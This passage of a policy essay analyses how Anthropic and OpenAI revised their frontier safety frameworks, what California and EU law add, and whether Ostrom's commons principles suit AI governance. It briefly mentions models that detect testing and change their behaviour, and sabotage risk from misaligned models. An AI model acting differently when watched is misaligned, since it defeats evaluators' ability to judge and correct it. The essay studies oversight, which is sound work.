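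The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. In version 3.0, Anthropic described it as compressing two years of past progress into one, which could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Version 3.1 chose the first meaning. Version 3.4, released in July, clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its old speed. AI would have doubled the pace compared with progress without it, but Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives no sign of that.

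Version 3.0 also moved many plans into a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but "not hard commitments". The policy names nobody who must approve changes to it. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it, and it keeps an archive so that others can check. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal set in February 2026 to match all its bug bounty participants at finding ways around its safeguards. The company met that goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October.

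### OpenAI's framework from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework as a beta on 18 December 2023 and called it a "living document" (OpenAI 2023). The company rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or below after safeguards, and could develop a model further only if every rating was high or below.

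OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on the most important risks, stronger requirements for minimising them and clearer operational guidance.

| Clause | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A high rating blocks release | No longer a tracked category |
| High capability | Safeguards must lower the rating before release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release |
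| Critical capability | Development stops unless safeguards lower the rating | OpenAI must have safeguards during development |
| A rival's release without comparable safeguards | No exception | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, under conditions |

The last row is the clearest move from "must" to "may". The removal of persuasion drew more attention at the time, including in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but denied that this excused OpenAI. The first version's critical level had described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, which would be more than a minor harm.

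Version 2 did not fully define some duties. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. It also concluded only that high cyber capability would "probably" trigger safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI used a model widely inside the company. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about much the same uncertainty. A published procedure for asking OpenAI what a clause meant might have resolved it before a release depended on the answer.

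On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in the framework, which was mostly written in 2023. Six weeks later, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify" its new practices, and it appears not to have released a finished replacement by early December. OpenAI's stricter rules on monitoring and internal use are therefore still not part of the framework.

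### Learning or loosening

The companies present their revisions as the result of learning. They wrote the first versions for abilities that no model yet had. OpenAI noted in August that its framework appeared "well before" models came near the present level in biology, hacking or self-improvement. A company that kept every clause would have to keep using tests it knew were poor. Some changes also place new burdens on the companies. Anthropic's trust gained power over outside reviews, and OpenAI's new monitoring uses a lot of computing power.

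Critics can point out that the relaxations in Anthropic's log mostly concern halting, security and testing deadlines, which can delay a product or add to its cost, while the additions mostly concern reports and reviews. Both companies also loosened rules with rivals in mind, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Both readings could be true. Anthropic may have learned that pausing alone would do little good, and it still ended up with a lighter duty. A company's stated reason therefore cannot settle the matter, because an honest developer and an evasive one could publish the same explanation.

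### A test of timing and the model in hand

The date of a change is better evidence. A company that weakens a rule just before it takes effect knows how the old text would constrain it, while one that does so long before can't yet know which model the change will benefit.

Suppose a company revising a rule honestly is equally likely to act in any of the 24 months before the rule would bind, while one trying to evade it has an 80% chance of acting in the last two. If both kinds of company are equally common, a change in the last two months is 91% likely to be evasive. But companies learn most about a threshold when they are close to it. If half of honest changes come in the last two months, the figure drops to 62%, so timing alone is weak evidence of evasion.

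A second useful question is whether the company applied the old rule to its pending model. If it did and changed the rule only for later models, it gained no immediate advantage. An evasive company would want the change to cover the pending model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the company's best example of a rule being changed before it had begun to bind, but when the company could see that point approaching. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with Version 3.0.

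The old policy's first requirement at that threshold was a case that identified the main risks from a misaligned model and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic had already voluntarily published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 made risk reports a regular requirement, so this part of the revision looks like learning from experience.

By contrast, Anthropic removed the duty to pause before it had ever stopped a model. Version 2.1 of its policy opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and version 3.0 dropped that commitment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and did not consider its newest released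 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

Anthropic thus dropped the unconditional rule less than nine months before it reached the kind of threshold meant to trigger that rule. This supports the loosening reading, although Anthropic had redefined the threshold in the meantime, and under the old policy it might have had adequate safeguards ready and been free to continue. The November announcement is also evidence against the simpler suspicion that Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and July to avoid ever crossing it. But the announcement came in a filing for a share sale, where concealing a material fact can carry heavy penalties, so it does not show what Anthropic would have disclosed under its own policy alone.

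Version 2.2 was a smaller change with tighter timing. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 and first applied ASL-3 eight days later, to Claude Opus 4. The new wording covered that model, so the change fails both parts of the test, although the reason Anthropic gave may have been sound.

The August 2026 rewrite is the case from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses some work |
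| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it is rewriting the framework |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical under the existing text |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI is still working on rules for its new practices |

The evidence favours learning as the explanation for OpenAI's rewrite, because Astra gained nothing from the change of text. The timing alone looks suspicious, since OpenAI announced the rewrite two weeks before designating Astra. But the company judged Astra by the old thresholds and, by its own account, accepted that the result required stronger safeguards during development and before release. It also added duties while the rewrite was under way.

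The result is weaker than it looks. Version 2 had not specified a response to Critical capabilities, so OpenAI had to decide that August what the old rule required. A company can easily comply with a duty it defines itself. The new text could also still raise the thresholds, so a fair judgment has to wait for that text.

### What the law adds

Until 2026, a developer could change its framework and leave outsiders to find the differences. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days.

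This is an information rule about rule-making. It does not give anyone outside the company a vote, forbid weakening the text, or require advance notice. A developer could relax a clause one week, release a model under it the next, and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic's promise to publish by the effective date is stricter than the law on this point.

The word "material" also leaves room for judgement. Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 "mostly clarificatory", but it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated research in its log. In practice, the developer decides first whether the duty to justify applies.

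Both companies keep separate documents for legal requirements, which may narrow the duty further. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators has its own process for updates and approval. If the law's duties apply only to these legal documents, a company could rewrite its better-known policy without having to give California a justification. A court might instead treat the two as parts of one framework, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

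Developers that sign the European code of practice must log each change to their framework, with the reasons for it, and send the updated text to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. The change does not need the office's approval. But the AI Act separately requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company cannot remove that duty by rewriting its framework.

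### State and federal authority

Rules made outside a company can also change. In the United States, both state and federal governments can change them. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could displace California's duty to justify revisions, New York's reporting deadlines and Illinois's audits, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges.

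Congress can override the states in two main ways. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding duties on the same subject, or a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states go further. The revised FRONTIER Act no longer contains a ceiling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think the draft clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

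A federal ceiling would help developers, which sell the same model in every state and would otherwise have to follow several sets of definitions and deadlines. But it would also make Congress's mistakes harder to correct. If Congress adopted a ceiling with only reporting duties, Illinois could not keep its audits to find out whether they worked better than reporting alone. A floor would allow such trials, though developers would have to duplicate some compliance work.

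California has tried to reduce that duplication without giving up its authority. Under Senate Bill 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's own incident reports. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model, but legislators would have to pass a bill to adopt any changes. Anthropic, by comparison, revised its policy four times in the 134 days after version 3.0. A developer cannot rewrite a statute just before a release, but an outdated threshold may stay in force for a year or more after people notice the problem.

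## Whether a framework built for shared resources fits AI developers

Legislators and companies revising their rules need to know which gap to fill first. The seven rule types provide no way to rank the gaps, because they only classify rules. Much of the evidence on which rules matter comes from Elinor Ostrom's research on villages that shared forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, and AI developers have little in common with those villages.

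Ostrom meant the IAD framework to suit every kind of policy setting, including courts and markets. But McGinnis (2017), in *Connecting Commons and the IAD Framework*, thinks it works best where people can jointly reshape the conditions they act under. It may suit large hierarchies poorly when the people at the top hold final authority, as they do in an AI company.

### What kind of good is at stake

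Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is excludable if its provider can keep people from using it, and subtractable if one person's use leaves less for others. Cole and McGinnis recount that Paul Samuelson used these properties in 1954 to separate public from private goods, and that the Ostroms introduced the term "common-pool resource" in 1977. The AI examples in the table are an interpretation and do not come from a published study.

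| | Subtractable | Not subtractable |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to exclude people | Private good: a loaf of bread; a day of an evaluator's time | Toll good: a cinema showing; an unpublished test result |
| Hard to exclude people | Common-pool resource: a fishery; public trust in AI | Public good: street lighting; safety from an AI-made pandemic |

Safety is a public good in this scheme, so developers are tempted to leave it to others. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes this argument about training data that help make models safer, but adds that the temptation depends on how consumers respond to safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to safety research, which has high upfront costs and also benefits others.

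Suppose a new safety method costs $40 million to develop and is worth $10 million to each of ten developers. No developer would pay for it alone, although the ten would gain $100 million between them. If each had to contribute $4 million, each would end up $6 million better off. The most important missing rule would then be a payoff rule that makes every developer contribute. The insurance paper suggests one way to do this. Developers that had to join an insurer they jointly owned would in effect be joining a shared research venture. Developers may share some safety advances without being required to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that certain advances offer little competitive advantage, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

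Public trust resembles a fishery, because one company's accident can use up trust that its rivals also depend on. Suppose a shortcut saves a developer $50 million but adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost ten developers $20 billion in lost sales, shared equally. The expected loss is $200 million for the industry but only $20 million for the developer, which is less than it saves, so it takes the shortcut. A boundary rule matters most here, because if a certifying body could expel careless developers, and customers paid attention to certification, more of the loss would fall on the company that caused it.

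Reading a test result doesn't use it up, but whoever holds it can keep it secret, which makes it a toll good. Publishing it makes it a public good, so the information rule determines which kind of good it is. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) argues more generally that excludability and subtractability are matters of degree and depend on technology and institutions.

For catastrophic risks, the public-good analysis should carry the most weight, because the harm to the public could far exceed the industry's lost sales. Protecting trust can conflict with safety, since a developer can preserve trust by hiding an accident. Information rules therefore matter even when the main gap is in payoff or boundary rules.

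### The evidence on Ostrom's eight principles

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom identified eight features of communities that had long managed a common-pool resource successfully, and she called these features design principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies. It split three of the principles in two and coded 77 cases by whether each condition was present and whether the community succeeded. A case supports a principle if the condition and success were both present or both absent.

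| Principle | Cases with data | Supporting cases per opposing case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the users | 63 | 5.3 |
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | 42 | 2.2 |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | 30 | 5.0 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 22 | 10.0 |
| 3. Users can take part in changing the rules | 49 | 2.8 |
| 4. Monitors are present | 63 | 3.8 |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 38 | 11.7 |
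| 5. Penalties that rise with the offence | 36 | 2.3 |
| 6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 42 | 3.2 |
| 7. Governments respect the users' right to organise | 51 | 2.2 |
| 8. Several layers of organisation | 51 | 2.0 |

Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. The difference was largest for accountable monitors. Of the 28 communities that had them, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten without them. Of the 40 communities with layered organisation, 27 succeeded, compared with four of the 11 without it. The 91 studies averaged 3.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means moderately supportive. The nine theoretical papers averaged 2.33, which means much of the criticism was abstract.

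These are associations, and causation can run the other way. One study of 95 forest systems in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, and concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were already in trouble. Cox and colleagues also lacked information on some of the principles for many cases. They recommend treating the principles as probabilistic. They did not test them on systems larger than communities.

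*Governing large-scale social-ecological systems* (Fleischman, Ban and colleagues, 2014) compared five larger systems: Indonesia's forests, Australia's Great Barrier Reef, pollution in the Rhine, the Atlantic bluefin tuna fishery and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The reef, the Rhine and the ozone treaty had better results, and all three had clear boundaries, good environmental monitoring and rules suited to the problem. Monitoring was weak in the forests and the tuna fishery.

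Accountability of monitors to users is the best-supported principle in small communities, but it had no clear support in these five cases. Instead, environmental groups, waterworks and farmers' associations helped with monitoring on the Rhine, and international agencies did the monitoring for the ozone treaty. That treaty also allows trade sanctions, and compliance is high even though no one has ever used them.

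The ozone case may make the prospects for AI look better than they are, because chemical companies found substitutes for the banned substances and a developer has no comparable substitute for its best model. The tuna fishery may be a closer parallel, since governments lobbied for their own fishing industries and routinely ignored or manipulated scientific advice on catches. Fleischman and colleagues chose the cases partly because they knew them well, and they present their findings as hypotheses.

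### When outsiders bear the harm

Fishers who overfish reduce their own future catch. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, lists this as one difference between local commons and global ones, where most of the harm falls on people who did not cause it. Cox and colleagues cite the political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, who argued that Ostrom's successful villages worked because their members were "mutually vulnerable". AI developers are vulnerable to one another's accidents, which can reduce public trust and prompt regulation, but most victims of a pandemic or a large cyberattack would be outside the industry. The industry could therefore follow all eight of Ostrom's principles among its own members and still impose the main risk on everyone else.

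Stern proposes rewriting the principles so that everyone with an interest in the outcome or affected by it has a meaningful part in making the rules, rather than just most users. Monitors should be independent of the users and answer to the same wider group. Under these revised principles, the public's lack of a position in AI safety arrangements is a central gap, whereas an analyst using the original principle might be satisfied once every developer had a vote.

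Stern also drops clear boundaries as a requirement for global resources and technological risks. That goes too far for frontier AI, because few companies can train the most capable models and a law can define that group, as California's does. Stern's position fits models with downloadable weights better, because anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them.

Irreversible harm creates another difficulty. Villagers could change their rules after a bad season, and a mild first penalty gave an offender a chance to reform. After a catastrophe, it may be too late for either. Mild first penalties still suit late reports and missing documents, but they are a poor fit for releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Stern would add investment in science, so that people know what to monitor before the damage occurs.

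*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that Ostrom's findings can be applied more widely because local and global problems have the same underlying logic. This is a good reason to expect free-riding among developers, but a weaker reason to expect them to restrain themselves on behalf of people outside the group.

### Unequal power and many centres of authority

In most of Ostrom's cases, the same people used the resource, maintained it, made the rules and enforced them. McGinnis credits much of the framework's success in Ostrom's work to this overlap. In frontier AI, companies build the models, governments test some of them, and the public bears much of the risk. A few companies and states also have far more money and influence than everyone else. Inequality affected the tuna fishery too, where Japan bought so much of the catch that it nearly had a veto.

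The rule types do reveal some of this power. Aggregation rules, or their absence, show that developers usually make the final decision on a release. But the rule types do not explain why a rule is missing. A coder can see from the text of New York's RAISE Act that it does not require an outside evaluator, but not that lawmakers removed that requirement because of opposition. McGinnis acknowledges that analysts in Ostrom's tradition tend to play down power. He describes an expanded version of the framework by Clement (2010), which also requires analysts to examine the economic and social sources of political power and the ways influential people shape public debate.

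*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the eight principles to resources that communities hold jointly, such as pooled data and publicly funded computing. These arrangements differ from a company, whose owners set the rules, because the community controls decisions collectively. The principles are therefore more useful for understanding dealings between developers, governments and the public than for understanding a company's internal decisions.

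Those dealings already involve many authorities. Ostrom's school uses the term "polycentric governance" for a system of many decision centres whose limited authority partly overlaps. Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, used evidence from irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world to challenge the idea that governments always manage resources better than users do. In AI, overlapping authority means that California can act when Congress does not, and a British tester may find a danger that an American one missed.

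But overlap gives protection only if the centres can act independently. A single request from the White House put the British institute's early access to American models in doubt. Similarly, if several testers all need the developer's permission, a refusal would stop all of them from testing.

Southern California's groundwater is a more encouraging case. McGinnis describes how water users built new institutions step by step in a politically contentious setting. Federal experts supplied data, courts concentrated on establishing facts instead of assigning blame, and state law let water districts tax their members. An official called a watermaster provided trusted information and helped resolve disputes, but did not regulate or enforce. The example suggests that an AI arbiter could be useful even without the power to punish, as long as it had reliable information and other bodies had legal authority.

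### Whether every gap needs a rule

Some arrangements work well without a rule that theory recommends. Cox and colleagues cite a study of water management in Nkayi, a district of Zimbabwe, where people preferred to spend time reaching consensus rather than impose penalties. The village that managed its water best was also known for its good harvests and lively social events. AI developers compete for customers and lack the villagers' close ties, so the example only weakly supports leaving out penalties. It better supports looking for substitutes for a rule before calling it missing.

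Adding a rule can also make matters worse. In Dhulikhel, Nepal, the municipality banned all harvesting of forest products, although villagers had customarily collected fallen twigs for firewood and leaves for animal bedding. Few people complied, and the forest came under heavy pressure. Similarly, if a government requires audits before enough qualified auditors exist, companies may buy certificates that mean little.

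Ostrom's own school warned against such blueprints, and some critics think the eight principles invite them. Cox and colleagues reply that an analyst can diagnose the type of problem and then choose among types of arrangement. For example, the United States used tradable permits to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations, but the same method may be less effective for carbon dioxide. For AI, an analyst can start by checking the default condition behind each gap to judge whether the gap needs a rule.

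Counting gaps can also be misleading. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated penalties on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. A count of written rules would not have shown this difference. McGinnis rewrites the eight principles as one long sentence to emphasise that they support one another. An analyst should therefore follow a decision through all the rules that affect it.

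### Two other ways to diagnose an arrangement

Simpler schemes exist. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, argues that frontier AI governance needs standards for what is safe enough, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that they do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, grades arrangements on six dimensions from political theory. The table gives an interpretation of how both schemes match the rule types.

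| Question | Rule types | Brundage | Rost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers do or prevent? | Choice, scope | Standards | No separate dimension |
| What do they gain or lose? | Payoff | Incentives | Accountability, in part |
| How can outsiders check? | Position, boundary, information | Evidence | Accountability |
| Who decides in a dispute? | Aggregation | Not covered | Corrigibility and non-domination, in part |
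| Could the people affected reasonably accept the arrangement? | Not covered | Not covered | Legitimacy |
| What happens if a body fails? | Not covered directly | Not covered | Institutional resilience |

Brundage first asks whether the standard is good enough. An analyst who only sorts rules can miss this, because a complete set of rules could enforce a threshold that is far too high. Brundage also looks beyond official penalties to insurance premiums, checks by investors and customers' purchasing requirements, which seldom appear in a safety framework. But the scheme has no category for how disagreements are settled. An analyst applying it to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would notice the unclear standard, the small fine and the inconclusive tests, but not that nobody outside OpenAI could settle the question before release. Brundage says the three parts are not exhaustive and also wants ways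 to identify the leading developers and share incident reports.

Rost rates six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each dimension. Companies' voluntary commitments fail on legitimacy, accountability, institutional resilience and non-domination, which requires that people be able to contest decisions that affect them. They are strained on corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or halt a system) and subsidiarity (whether decisions are made at the right level). The UK institute fails only on corrigibility, because it cannot require changes to a model or block its release.

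These dimensions reveal weaknesses that rule coding can miss. The UK institute has no statutory basis, so a minister could change or close it, although its openly published testing software would survive. Rost also points out that disclosure helps less when a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

The grades are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot show whether voluntary commitments fail because the models are so capable or because companies designed weak rules. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Rost wrote in April 2026 that no institution could compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment, but two months later the US government used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's models.

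A failing grade for accountability would also leave officials to decide whether to create an auditor, give an existing one access to the models, or require someone to act on an auditor's findings. The rule types treat these as separate tasks.
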